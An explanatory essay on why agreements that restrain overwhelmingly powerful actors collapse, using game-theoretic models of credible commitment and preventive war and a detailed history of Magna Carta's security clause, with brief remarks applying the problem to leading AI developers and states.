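# Why binding agreements on overwhelmingly powerful actors collapse, and what survives

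## What does it mean to bind an actor that no one can overpower?

A charter, a treaty or a cartel agreement can set limits on a party much stronger than the others who sign it. English barons forced King John to grant such a document in 1215, the victors of the First World War imposed one on Germany in 1919, and oil producers have tried for decades to hold one another, including the largest, to quotas. Many of these documents named a body to enforce them. Many failed once the strong party could defy the enforcers, but parts of some lasted for centuries. Lawyers, historians and political scientists have written about the problem, as have economists who use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

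An ordinary contract works because someone more powerful than both sides can enforce it. If a builder takes a deposit and never builds, the customer can sue, a judge can order repayment, and officers of the state can seize the builder's van. The builder knows this, which is why most such contracts never reach court. If the builder is a king, the last step fails because the officers work for him. The economists Leeson and Suarez (2016) argue in *An economic analysis of Magna Carta* that a ruler will refuse to enforce a contract against himself when he would gain by breaking it, which is the only time anyone needs the enforcement. Thomas Hobbes had made the same point in 1651: "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound." The legal scholar Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, calls this line still compelling though far from decisive.

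Appointing a judge over the king leaves open why the king would obey a judge who has no soldiers. Levinson thinks that lawyers who rely on courts to enforce constitutions still have to answer that question. James Madison, the main designer of the United States Constitution, worried about this more than most of his successors have. He called written rights "parchment barriers", and told Thomas Jefferson in 1788 that if a rebellion alarmed both the people and the government, no written prohibition would stop them from suspending habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to challenge detention in court, as Abraham Lincoln did in 1861.

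*Law for States* (Goldsmith and Levinson, 2009) argues that constitutional law has the same weakness as international law, because no force stands above the government to enforce either. Lawyers usually treat this as a defect of international law alone, since there is no world police, and regard constitutional law as secure. If the paper is right, medieval charters and arms treaties are cases of the same problem, and evidence about one bears on the other.

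### The terms

The *dominant party* is the actor that the others want to restrain and that is strong enough to defy any one of them. King John in 1215 is the standard example.

A *credible commitment* is a promise that others believe because keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest when the time comes. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) uses the example of a loan to a king. If he will need to borrow again, and lenders shun defaulters, he has a reason to repay and they have a reason to believe him. That reason can disappear even if the terms of the loan don't change. Medieval rulers mostly repaid, but Edward I of England seized the wealth of the Jews, who had lent to him, once Italian merchants began operating on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France turned on the Templars in similar circumstances. A king who may lose his throne in this year's war also has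 little reason to protect his ability to borrow next year.

A *self-enforcing agreement* is one that each party prefers to keep, given how the others would respond to a violation, even though no higher authority compels it to. For example, two countries might cut their tariffs, each ready to raise them again if the other does. Telser (1987), in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, defined the idea more narrowly, as an agreement in which the parties themselves judge whether a violation has occurred and the only remedy is to end the agreement. That remedy suits merchants, who can stop dealing with a cheat, but it does little for a king's subjects because, as Leeson and Suarez note, most of them could never afford to leave the country. Holding a ruler to an agreement therefore usually requires a stronger threat than leaving.

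An *enforcement committee* is a named body that an agreement empowers to judge breaches and to order or carry out a response, like the twenty-five barons whom Magna Carta authorised to seize King John's castles. *Verification* is how one party checks that another is complying. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do this for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have forsworn nuclear weapons. A *withdrawal clause* lets a party leave lawfully, usually after notice. The NPT has one, and only North Korea has left, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from a Washington research centre.

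### Stronger than whom?

Whether an actor can be overpowered depends on how many others act against him together. A king may be stronger than any one baron but weaker than all of them combined. Suppose he can field 10 units of force and each of four barons can field 4. One or two rebels would lose, but three would win, with 12 units against 10. So no baron will rebel unless he expects at least two others to join him, and if each doubts the rest, the king can do as he likes even though together they could beat him. The king can also escape restraint without becoming any stronger, by persuading two of the barons to stay at home.

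Leeson and Suarez give two reasons why groups of subjects, such as the barons, may not expect help from each other. They may read the king's promise differently, so that one group sees a violation where another sees nothing unusual. Or the promise may protect only some of them, so the rest have no reason to fight for it. Both are partly problems of drafting, so better wording can help even though the text can't enforce itself.

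In the model in Myerson (2008), *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, a strong ruler benefits when his supporters can solve this problem. A leader needs captains to beat his rivals and promises them income after victory. Once he has won, he is tempted to stop paying some of them. If each captain can see only his own dealings with the leader, the leader can cheat one without the others noticing. The captains foresee this, so he can credibly recruit only a limited force. If he instead gathers them in a court, they all hear any captain's complaint, and he may lose everyone's support by cheating one. His promises become believable, so he can recruit more captains and is better off than when he could cheat them individually. The court protects only the captains. The general population is not a party to the bargain, and nothing in the model makes the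 leader keep promises to people whose support he doesn't need.

The same question of relative strength arises in AI for a frontier developer that has moved ahead of its rivals and regulators, and for a state that leads other states. A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time, is still subject to a government with courts and police, but that government might not notice a broken promise or might not be willing to act on it. The leading state has no government above it, so only other states can push back, alone or together.

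### What can survive a collapse

People who say that an agreement collapsed may mean that its text lost its force, that the body that enforces it stopped working, or that the dominant party stopped holding back. Often one of these happens without the others.

A legal text can remain in force even when people don't follow it. The US Supreme Court has prohibited official prayer in public schools for decades, but Goldsmith and Levinson observe that the prayers continued in some parts of the country. Enforcement bodies can also survive violations of the rules they enforce. The United Nations Security Council still meets, although Goldsmith and Levinson count the 2003 invasion of Iraq as one of hundreds of violations of the UN Charter. Restraint can also exist without a text or an enforcer. No American president served more than two terms before Franklin Roosevelt won a third in 1940, and the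 constitutional amendment setting a two-term limit came only in 1951. Magna Carta is the most famous mixed case, since its enforcement committee vanished within months but its text came back and limited later kings.

The weaker parties wanted to restrain the powerful actor's conduct, so restraint is arguably the best measure of success. But a surviving text is still useful. The barons in the example above needed a shared idea of what counts as a violation, and an old document that everyone knows can supply one long after its original enforcers have gone. Goldsmith and Levinson describe the US Constitution partly as a focal point, which people rally to because they expect others to do the same.

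### How agreements end

The dominant party can openly break an agreement, as King John did within 90 days of granting Magna Carta. A party can also cheat in secret while claiming to comply, as the German army did in the 1920s when it trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. It can withdraw lawfully, as Russia did in 2023 from the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, aircraft and artillery. Or an outside authority can annul the agreement. Pope Innocent III declared Magna Carta void in August 1215 at John's request, so it was both breached and annulled.

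The distinction matters because a safeguard against one ending may do nothing about another. Verification is meant to catch hidden cheating. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes have argued that a high chance of discovery deters violations even without sanctions, because it reduces what the violator can expect to gain. That seems right where the gain depends on secrecy, but a party willing to break the agreement openly has to fear only how the other parties respond. Penalties for breach don't apply to a party that withdraws under the agreement's own terms, though leaving may still hurt it. Schmidt argues in *Damaged Relations* that the other members of a treaty afterwards ratify fewer agreements with a state that has quit. As for annulment, about all the weaker parties can do is establish beforehand whose consent makes the promise binding, and get that consent before they rely on it.

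### Limits of reasoning from past cases

Historical cases are most of the evidence there is, and they can mislead in both directions.

Famous agreements are disproportionately the ones that failed, so anyone who knows only those will be too pessimistic. Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, scored nineteen agreements, or groups of similar agreements, that have limited conventional forces in Europe since 1918. Lippert rated nine as full successes, six as partial successes and four as failures. The well-known naval treaties did poorly. The Washington treaty of 1922 was a partial success, and the London treaties and the Anglo-German agreement of 1935 were failures. The full successes were arrangements that few people have heard of, such as those for the Åland Islands in the Baltic and for Svalbard in the Arctic.

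The nineteen agreements aren't a representative sample either. Lippert left out some very short-lived agreements that outside events nullified, such as the 1918 Treaty of Brest-Litovsk between Germany and Russia, which Germany's defeat made void. Some of the scores are also debatable. The 2008 peace plan for Georgia counts as a full success, although Russian troops stayed in the country's two breakaway regions.

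Untested promises have the opposite effect, because they look like successes. Goldsmith and Levinson suspect that many constitutional rules forbid things that powerful people have little desire to do. They note that the US Supreme Court has seldom opposed a united national majority. When it did so over the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's economic programme of the 1930s, the backlash nearly destroyed it. Likewise, many members of the NPT have neither an interest in nuclear weapons nor the resources to build them, so their perfect compliance is almost no evidence of the treaty's strength.

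States choose their treaties, and may keep them only because the treaties require little. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates this with a school board member who finds that orchestras that rehearse less play no more wrong notes at concerts than others, and concludes that rehearsal is useless. She has missed that the under-rehearsed orchestras chose easier music. The paper defines a treaty's *depth* as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In its illustrative model of two countries that would otherwise charge tariffs of 100 percent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. A long record of compliance with shallow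 treaties is therefore poor evidence that states would comply with deep ones.

States choose which treaties to sign, and this can distort the statistics even when the obligation is real. Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty commits members to lift restrictions on payments for trade and other current transactions. An earlier study by Beth Simmons had found that signatories were up to 27 percent less likely to impose such restrictions. But *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) found that, among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions dropped from 70 to 31 percent about four years before signature. After controls, their conduct in those years was indistinguishable from that of countries already bound. On this view, comparing signatories with other countries is like judging a drug by comparing sick people who chose to take it with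 healthy people who did not. Von Stein concluded that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Daniel Hopkins disputed both the statistics and the logic. A treaty can select willing members and also hold them to their word later, so proving the first effect does not disprove the second. The Fund also urged members to lift their restrictions before signing, so the treaty may have caused some of the improvement seen before they signed. The effect of the NPT is similarly unresolved, across a larger body of research. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* covers 13 quantitative studies, which reach a variety of results.

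Compliance is therefore strong evidence that an agreement binds the dominant party only if that party at some point wanted to do what it had agreed not to do, could have done it, and held back. Goldsmith and Levinson point to two such cases in the United States. Populous states accept a Senate in which the smallest state has as many votes as they do, and popular presidents leave office at the end of their second term.

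## Why do promises weaken as the promiser grows stronger?

A party that could profit by breaking its word needs some reason to keep it, and the usual reason is what it would lose afterwards. Economists who study repeated dealings write this as a condition. Let G be the one-time gain from breaking the promise, q the chance that a breach brings lasting punishment, L the loss in each later period if the punishment comes, and δ (the Greek letter delta) the weight that the party gives to the next period relative to this one, between 0 and 1. The party keeps its word if

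G ≤ q × L × δ/(1 − δ)

The fraction at the end converts a loss repeated in every future period into an equivalent loss today. A loss of L next period counts as δL today, the same loss a period later counts as δ²L, and the series δ + δ² + δ³ + … sums to δ/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9 the sum is 9, so a party this patient regards a loss of 10 in every future period as equal to a loss of 90 now.

Suppose a ruler with δ = 0.9 would lose 10 per period under punishment and thinks punishment 80 percent likely. He keeps his promise unless breaking it would gain him more than 0.8 × 10 × 9 = 72. As he grows stronger, his subjects become less likely to dare to punish him, so q falls to 0.5, and their punishment hurts him less, so L falls to 4. The limit drops to 0.5 × 4 × 9 = 18. He would now break his promise for a gain of 40, which he used to refuse, though he is as patient and honest as before. In practice,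 G may well rise too, since a stronger ruler can seize more.

A crisis can do the same damage without any change in power. If q and L return to 0.8 and 10 but δ falls to 0.5, as for a ruler who doubts he will be around next year, the limit is 8. That assumes the danger continues every year. If he instead faces a single dangerous year with even odds of survival, and normal life afterwards, the limit only halves, to 36. By this arithmetic, his creditors should fear a long war much more than a short one.

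L is the difference between the party's position inside the agreement and its position outside, so anything that improves the outside position weakens the promise. Edward I and Philip IV, for example, plundered their lenders once other money was available. Harsh terms also weaken the promise, by worsening the position inside. Leeson and Suarez point out that a promise may strip a ruler of so much authority that he would rather risk losing his throne than keep his word. Subjects strong enough to extort such a promise can therefore demand too much, because the king may sign only to survive until he can fight them on better terms.

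The condition also assumes that someone will be left to punish a broken promise. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, they may fail to keep the peace, however long they expect to be neighbours, because a man who trusts the other and is killed can't retaliate.

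### When the others can see the change coming

So far the weaker parties have simply suffered the change in power. If they can see it coming, they may act first.

Political scientists who model war mathematically have mostly explained it by uncertainty. One side misjudges the other's strength or resolve and demands too much, which leads to war. In these models, fully informed countries never fight, because war destroys things of value that they can always agree to divide instead. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, thinks this gives a strange account of 1939. Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the East.

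In Powell's alternative, war can occur without any uncertainty. A country that is weak now but will soon be strong has to offer its rival at least as much as the rival could expect from fighting today. It can hand over only so much at once, so it must promise the rest out of future income. But by then it will be strong and have no reason to pay. If the credible part of the offer is worth less to the rival than fighting, the rival attacks while it still has the advantage.

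An invented example shows how small a shift in power can lead to war. Two states contest a prize worth 1 per period, with a discount factor of δ = 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. War would settle ownership for good but destroy a fifth of the value, leaving 8. The declining state has a 0.70 chance of winning now, so war is worth 0.70 × 8 = 5.6 to it. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole prize this period, which is 1. From the next period, its chance of winning falls to w, and the rising state will concede just enough to make war not worthwhile. That is 0.8w per period, or 7.2w in today's terms. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 7.2w to the declining state, which is less than 5.6 whenever w is below about 0.64. A fall of just over six percentage points is enough to make it prefer war now, even though both states know they would be better off dividing 10 than fighting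 over 8.

The result depends heavily on who sets the terms. The example combines Powell's way of counting the cost of war with the bargaining rules in Fearon's model, where the rising state makes the demands. In Powell's own version, the declining state makes the offers. It concedes only what its rival could win by fighting and keeps everything saved by avoiding war. These savings are worth another 1.8 to the declining state, so it attacks only if w is below about 0.39. Powell concludes that bargaining power cushions a state against decline. A lasting right to set the terms would be valuable to the weakening side of an agreement, but the strengthening side would have to keep respecting it.

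Speed matters as well as size. In Powell's version, a fall from 0.70 to 0.30 in one period leads to war. If the same fall comes in four equal steps, the declining state can take the whole prize in each of the first four periods, while its rival waits for better days. Peace is then worth about 6.3 to it, against 5.6 for war. Powell's general condition is that bargaining is sure to break down when

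δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

Here B is the value of the whole stream, and M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and the declining state could each get by fighting. The left-hand side is how much the rising state's prospects in a war improve from one period to the next, which is 2.64 for the sudden fall to 0.30. The right-hand side is what peace saves, which is 2 in the example.

A concession can itself shift the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. Fearon says the Finns refused largely because they did not trust him to stop there, and a war followed that both sides had wanted to avoid. In these models, states trade land without fighting when each small transfer changes the military odds only slightly. War becomes a risk when a single transfer, such as that of a mountain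 pass, shifts the odds sharply. If war destroys a fifth of the value at stake and the state ceding territory sets the terms, Powell's formula puts the necessary shift at 25 percentage points for very patient states.

Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, and need not expect an attack. Before 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans. The Russians might have liked to promise moderation, but nobody could have held them to it once they were stronger. Fearon doubts that this reasoning alone produced the war, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way over Serbia. His more cautious view, that fear of decline makes leaders readier to run risks, fits the July crisis better than the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to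 1918 began as a preventive war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the power shift problem to American promises about AI, along with the type shift problem, which is that the people or aims behind a promise may change.

### Why a clear limit can help the weak

The barons in the earlier example could beat the king together, but each would fight only if he expected others to join him. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats policing a ruler as this kind of coordination problem and argues that limits on officials last only if they are self-enforcing.

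*The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005), a later paper, starts from a society of one sovereign and two citizens. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a ruler breaks a promise to two lords and each loses 3 as a result. If both rebel, they reverse the breach and each loses only 1. If one rebels alone, he fails and loses 5 on top of the original 3. A lord who thinks the other will join him with probability p expects −8 + 7p from rebelling and −3 from staying at home, so he rebels only if p is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

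Two outcomes are therefore stable. If each lord expects the other to rebel, both do, and a ruler who foresees this keeps his promise. If each expects the other to stay at home, neither rebels, and the ruler can break his promise unpunished. The lords are equally strong and equally aggrieved in both cases, and differ only in what they expect. The q in the repeated-dealing condition therefore depends partly on what the weaker parties believe about one another.

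A written limit can change those beliefs if it is clear and public. If the ruler promises only to govern justly, the lords can disagree over whether a new tax breaks that promise. But if he promises to take no more than a stated sum without their consent, then when he takes more, each lord knows that the ruler has broken his word and knows that the other knows it too. This allows them to act at the same time, even though they have no more soldiers than before.

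A clever ruler will try to make the two lords' interests differ. He might take 3 from one lord and give 2 of it to the other, who now does better by staying at home. This bribe is a simple case of the asymmetries that, according to Weingast's abstract, citizens find hard to resolve on their own. The favoured lord has a reason to refuse only if he expects to need his neighbour's help one day and thinks he will lose it by taking the money.

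Leeson and Suarez warn against promises that protect only some subjects. Their example is a royal charter for England's Jews, which King John confirmed in 1201. It gave them the right to hold land from the king, own movable property, and live and travel freely in the kingdom. Edward I expelled them in 1290. The charter's terms were fairly specific, but it benefited only a small community, so nobody else had much reason to fight for it.

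Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, consider punishments milder than rebellion that ordinary people can impose, such as refusing to deal with an offender or damaging his reputation. These too need a shared standard of what deserves punishment. In their model, the standard must be clear, open and stable, among other features that lawyers usually value for different reasons. They concede that they do not yet know how to build such an order where none exists.

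The record of constitutions suggests that this is hard. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 have a half-life of sixteen years, though nearly all of them set written limits on rulers. According to Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, a constitution that lasts must also lower the stakes of politics for both ordinary citizens and powerful elites. This is consistent with the repeated-dealing condition, because a party that stands to lose everything by obeying the rules has a G too large for any plausible punishment to match.

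### Would anyone carry out the punishment?

Punishing a powerful party usually hurts the people who do it. Lenders who boycott a defaulting king lose his business, and allies who abandon a bully lose its protection. After the breach, both sides could gain by making a new bargain, and if the dominant party expects one, it has little reason to fear punishment. In the example with a limit of 72, if everyone knows the victims will relent after two periods, the expected loss is 0.8 × 10 × (0.9 + 0.81), and the limit falls to about 14.

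This objection seriously weakens the idea that a ruler's private reputation with each supporter can hold him to his promises. In Myerson's model of leaders and their captains, a leader without a court could still recruit a limited force. When Myerson considers only outcomes that would survive renegotiation, such a leader can recruit nobody. Only leaders whose supporters can judge them and bring them down can recruit in that setting. The possibility of renegotiation thus strengthens the case for a body in which the weaker parties act together, at least where its members can remove the leader.

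Staying ready to punish also costs money, even in years when nobody breaks the agreement. In a separate model by Powell, states must divide their resources between arms and consumption, and at least one of them prefers war whenever fighting costs less than continued deterrence. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the United States had to stay ready indefinitely to deter the Soviet Union, the cost might drive it to war or into some form of dictatorship. He even asked whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. Weaker parties may instead stop paying for deterrence, and then q falls even though nobody decided to let the dominant party go unpunished.

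Weingast's argument only partly answers the older complaint that a text is no substitute for power. A clear rule can help people combine the strength they already have, but even perfect coordination won't help if the dominant party can defeat all of them together. Levinson asks why the strong would obey courts, and the same question applies to any other institution set up to guard a promise.

Levinson does think that arrangements can become harder to undo as they age. People make plans and investments around them and then resist change. Some arrangements enrich or organise their own defenders, as the American tax deduction for mortgage interest did with homeowners and lenders. A group's right to vote tends to last because its members will not vote to lose it. Levinson suggests that decision-making bodies may become more entrenched than particular policies. A group that dislikes today's decision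 can still expect to win some later ones, and it cannot be sure in advance which.

A strong party can use the same processes for itself. Levinson cites an account in which James Michael Curley, four times mayor of Boston, and Robert Mugabe, the dictator of Zimbabwe, used inflammatory rhetoric and harsh redistribution to make their opponents emigrate, leaving fewer people inclined to oppose them. A restraint therefore becomes more secure over time only if its beneficiaries grow in number or strength faster than the dominant party can disperse them, and a party whose power is rising quickly may leave them very little time to do so.

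### What reputation can do, and what the strong still need

North and Weingast say that they have very seldom seen a ruler earn trust simply by behaving well for long enough. Wars became steadily more expensive in early modern Europe, so in the terms of the repeated-dealing condition, a major war raised G and lowered δ at the same time. A good peacetime record is weak evidence of how a king will behave under that strain, because he built it when keeping his word was easy.

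North and Weingast see institutions as a complement to reputation. Reputation can make a ruler keep promises in ordinary years, but when it fails, a rule must take some decisions out of the ruler's hands. English public borrowing after 1688 is their main evidence. They argue that the rule must be self-enforcing, even in a crisis.

The more hopeful reply is that even dominant parties want things from other people. They may need lenders, allies or recruits for a war, and a ruler can often collect more revenue from his subjects if he leaves them some security. The people who supply this money and help can withhold it, which keeps L above zero. Myerson's leaders accept a court to win recruits.

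A powerful party has more reason to keep its promises if it expects to go on needing other people's help. A leader who wants recruits for one campaign has less reason to honour their pensions afterwards than one who expects to fight again. As a party grows stronger, it may need fewer people, or find others who will provide the same help without asking for promises.

Before that point, the rising state in Fearon's model can gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new power, because that may save it from attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. When one state gained territory, its neighbours expected balancing gains of their own, and sometimes got them. Such a transfer reassures the neighbours more than a promise of good behaviour, if the rising state can't easily take the territory back.

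## Why did Magna Carta outlive its enforcement committee?

King John came to Runnymede, a meadow beside the Thames, in June 1215 because he had lost London. He had taxed his barons heavily to pay for two failed wars in France, and that May a group of them renounced their allegiance and took the city with the help of its townsmen. John wanted his capital back, and the barons wanted limits on his power to tax, fine and imprison them and to seize their property. After sixteen years of his rule, they would not rely on his word alone. Their safeguard, which historians call clause 61 or the security clause, came near the end of the charter.

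### What the security clause required

The barons were to choose twenty-five of their number, and the king had no say in the choice. In The Magna Carta Project's full translation, the clause covered wrongs by the king or any of his officials against anyone. Someone had to report the offence to four of the twenty-five, who would then go to the king, or to his chief minister if he was abroad, and demand redress.

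If the king did nothing within forty days, the four would refer the case to the rest of the committee. The twenty-five, together with "the commune of the whole land", could then take his castles, lands and possessions, and press him in any other way they could, until they judged that he had put things right. They had to spare the king, the queen and their children. Once he had made amends, they had to obey him again. Medieval lords routinely seized a tenant's goods until he did what he owed them, and the barons applied this remedy, called distraint, to the king.

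The drafters planned for ways the committee might fail. If a member died, left the country or could not act, the others would choose his replacement. If members disagreed, or some refused to come, a majority of those present could bind all twenty-five. The clause set no minimum attendance, so if only nine came, five of them could order the seizure of the king's castles.

John also gave everyone permission to swear to obey the twenty-five and help them act against him, and he promised to make the unwilling swear too. The oath addressed the coordination problem that Weingast later described, because a man who had watched his neighbours swear in public had more reason to expect them to act against the king.

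Finally, John promised to seek nothing from anyone that would revoke or reduce the charter, and agreed that anything he did obtain would be void. Vincent (2015) notes in *Ten Letters on Anglo-Papal Diplomacy, July-September 1215* that an earlier draft named the pope and required the archbishop, the bishops and the pope's envoy Pandulf to give bonds for the king's promise. The final text left out both the pope's name and the bonds.

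### The committee at work

Only a handful of the committee's letters survive. *A New Letter of the Twenty-Five Barons of Magna Carta* (Vincent, 2015) lists them, including one that Vincent and his colleagues had just found in a manuscript at Lambeth Palace in London. In that letter, written around 19 June 1215, five of the barons addressed the sheriff and other royal officials of Kent. They named four knights who would receive the county's oaths and attend the election of twelve more knights to investigate official abuses.

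The king sent out his own letters to the same effect. Vincent, in *Magna Carta and Peace*, suggests that each royal letter travelled with a baronial one, and that such pairs went to almost every county. If so, the committee briefly shared control of local government with the king. A story circulated that John's foreign mercenaries joked he was now just one of twenty-five kings.

John cooperated at first. On 27 June he ordered his officials to seize the lands and goods of anyone who refused the oath to the committee of twenty-five. Vincent's *John restores the land of former rebels* describes dozens of orders from a single week returning castles, manors and offices. Robert fitz Walter, the rebel commander, recovered Hertford Castle, and Eustace de Vescy got back his hunting rights in Northumberland. Both men sat on the committee, as did many of the others who gained, so several of the people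 empowered to judge whether John had restored enough were also claimants.

Other letters show the barons preparing for war or already fighting one. In July, fitz Walter and his allies warned a colleague that London was in danger and summoned him to a tournament just outside it. On 30 September, three earls ordered Brian de Lisle to hand over Knaresborough Castle in Yorkshire to the man the twenty-five had awarded it to, and told the keeper of Yorkshire to have the county help that man recover it. The barons even awarded three northern counties to the king of Scots, in a document now lost.

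No letter on the list records four barons bringing a complaint and then waiting forty days, as the clause required. There was hardly time for it, since the peace took effect on 19 June and by 5 September royal letters were again describing England as at war. That is 78 days, less than two of the forty-day periods.

### How the peace broke down

The two sides had made a separate treaty about London, which Vincent dates to 19 or 20 June. The barons would keep the city until 15 August, and Stephen Langton, the archbishop of Canterbury, would hold the Tower. By then John was to restore everything he had offered to, along with whatever else a majority of the twenty-five judged he owed. If he did, he would get the city and the Tower back; otherwise the barons and the archbishop would keep them until he had.

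This resembles escrow, in which a third party holds assets that someone will lose if they break a promise. But the third party, Langton, held only the Tower. The barons held the city themselves, and their own committee decided whether John had earned its return. Even Langton's neutrality is doubtful, because Vincent found that at least three of the four knights the barons appointed in Kent held land from Langton.

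By July each side had grounds for complaint. Vincent's *Conference at Oxford* reports that the bishops certified that the barons had promised John any security he wanted for the peace, except castles or hostages, and then refused to give him charters acknowledging their loyalty. People in the north attacked the king's manors, sold his timber and slaughtered his game. John removed some of the foreign officers whom the charter banned from office, but kept using two of them and left another, Philip Mark, as sheriff of Nottingham. The bishops also declared that the clause on abuses in the royal forests didn't abolish any custom the forests needed to survive, which gave the king a way to resist almost any reform there.

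The barons still held London after the August deadline. Leeson and Suarez write that John disregarded the charter, but Vincent, in *Magna Carta*, cites both the barons' refusal to give up the city and the king's refusal to expel his foreign sheriffs and constables. Both sides had broken or evaded terms, and the barons controlled the only body with authority to decide who was at fault.

### Release by the pope

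John could turn to the pope to escape the charter. In 1213, to end a long quarrel with Innocent III, he had given England and Ireland to the papacy and received them back as the pope's vassal for 1,000 marks a year. He had since also taken a crusader's vow, which entitled him to the Church's protection. In July 1215, probably soon after the Oxford meeting, he sent word of the charter to Rome.

Innocent replied on 24 August. In Vincent's translation, he complains that the barons had made themselves both judges and executors in their own case and had obtained the agreement by "violence and fear". He also reports John's argument that a king whose realm belonged to the Roman church could not change anything in it to the pope's disadvantage without permission. Innocent declared the charter void for ever. He forbade John, under threat of excommunication, to observe it, and said he would have cancelled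 it even if John had wished to keep it.

The promise in clause 61 was useless against this because it bound John, not Innocent, who had never agreed to it and didn't think a vassal could limit his lord's authority. Even a king who wanted to honour the charter would now have risked his soul by doing so. The barons' scheme relied on oaths, and the Church, which gave oaths much of their force, also claimed the power to dissolve them.

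The barons needed force to get the promise, and their use of force was also the best argument for cancelling it. Vincent compares this to the case of Archbishop Thomas Becket, who in 1164 got out of an agreement that John's father had forced on him. Later popes released Henry III in 1261 and Edward I in 1305 from concessions to their subjects. The last recorded payment of John's tribute came in 1333, according to the British Library (2015).

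Yet the annulment didn't cause the collapse, because the war had already restarted by the time it reached England, which Vincent estimates was shortly after 20 September. An older papal letter had more effect. Innocent wrote it on 7 July, before he knew about Runnymede, to excommunicate those who disturbed the kingdom. His commissioners published it at Dover on 5 September, the same day that royal letters mentioned war. John's hope of a release may have made him less willing to compromise over the summer, but that is a guess about his motives.

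### The king's side takes up the charter

The barons tried to replace the king instead of fighting for the charter's limits on him. They invited Louis, the eldest son of the French king, to take the English throne, and Vincent points out that they made no attempt to persuade him or his father to reissue the charter.

John died in October 1216, leaving a nine-year-old heir, Henry III, while Louis held London. In November the boy's guardian, William Marshal, and the pope's representative, Guala Bicchieri, reissued Magna Carta under their own seals. The royal party was now offering the charter to persuade the country that Henry would rule better than his father.

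They cut about a third of it, including the committee and the clauses requiring the king to return property he had seized unjustly. They also dropped clause 12, which had required the "common counsel" of the kingdom for aids (a kind of tax) and scutage (a payment the king took in place of military service). According to commentary from The Magna Carta Project, nobody before 1215 had claimed that scutage needed the payers' consent. They kept the limits on arbitrary arrest and seizure.

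The rebels rejected the offer in 1216. A year later they were close to defeat and accepted a slightly altered version, together with a new Charter of the Forest. The 1215 text had promised to abolish "evil customs" in the royal forests without defining them, whereas the new charter set out detailed rules.

Henry issued the definitive text under his own seal in 1225, in return for a tax of a fifteenth of his subjects' movable goods. He needed the money for an army because Louis, now king of France, had invaded Henry's remaining lands there the year before. According to the charter's wording, Henry issued it "spontaneously" and of his own free will.

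Innocent's objections no longer applied to the reissued charter. The pope's own representative had sealed the versions of 1216 and 1217, so the papacy could hardly call the charter an insult to its authority. A king who had declared that he was acting freely, and had taken money in return, could not easily plead duress later. The barons of 1215 had tried to prevent an annulment by making John promise not to seek one, whereas the reissues gave a pope much less reason to grant one.

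### Three conditions for a charter that enforces itself

Leeson and Suarez think the two texts had different fates because a constitution must meet three conditions to enforce itself. It must publicly set limits clear enough for ruler and subjects to agree on what counts as a violation. Both the ruler and the people who bargain with him must expect to gain from it. And it must serve the interests of every group whose help a successful revolt would need.

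They find that the 1215 charter met the last condition. It gave something to barons, clergy, knights and towns, and many clauses protected every free man. It even limited the fines the king could impose on villeins (unfree peasants). This breadth was prudent as well as generous because the barons needed allies, although *Archbishop Langton and Magna Carta* (2011) notes that some historians have credited Langton with it.

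The 1215 text failed the other two conditions. Its forest and restitution clauses depended on undefined words such as "evil" and "unjustly", and few communities received a copy. It also was not mutually beneficial, because John gained little beyond temporary relief from pressure. With a baronial committee entitled to seize his castles, he would have been king in little more than name, so Leeson and Suarez think he preferred to risk another revolt. In their view the reissues fixed these defects, and officials now had instructions to read the text aloud in county courts.

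Mutual benefit is the most convincing part of the explanation for Magna Carta's survival. Clause 61 left John with little to lose by abandoning the agreement, whereas the 1225 bargain paid Henry III to uphold the charter.

The argument about publicity is weaker. John's letters of June 1215 ordered sheriffs to have the charter read in public and to have people swear the oath to the twenty-five. The official record of the letters' dispatch lists only thirteen copies of the charter, so people may have known about the committee without knowing the detailed rules it was meant to enforce.

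A clause did not have to be clear to survive. The most famous promise in the charter protects a free man from punishment except by the lawful judgment of his equals or "by the law of the land". Vincent observes that no single book set out the law of the land, and that the king's own authority determined which judgments were lawful. Yet this vague clause is still law in England. Parties can live with an ambiguity for a long time if nothing forces them to resolve it. The restitution clauses were probably more dangerous because someone had to decide within about two months who owned particular castles, with control of London at stake.

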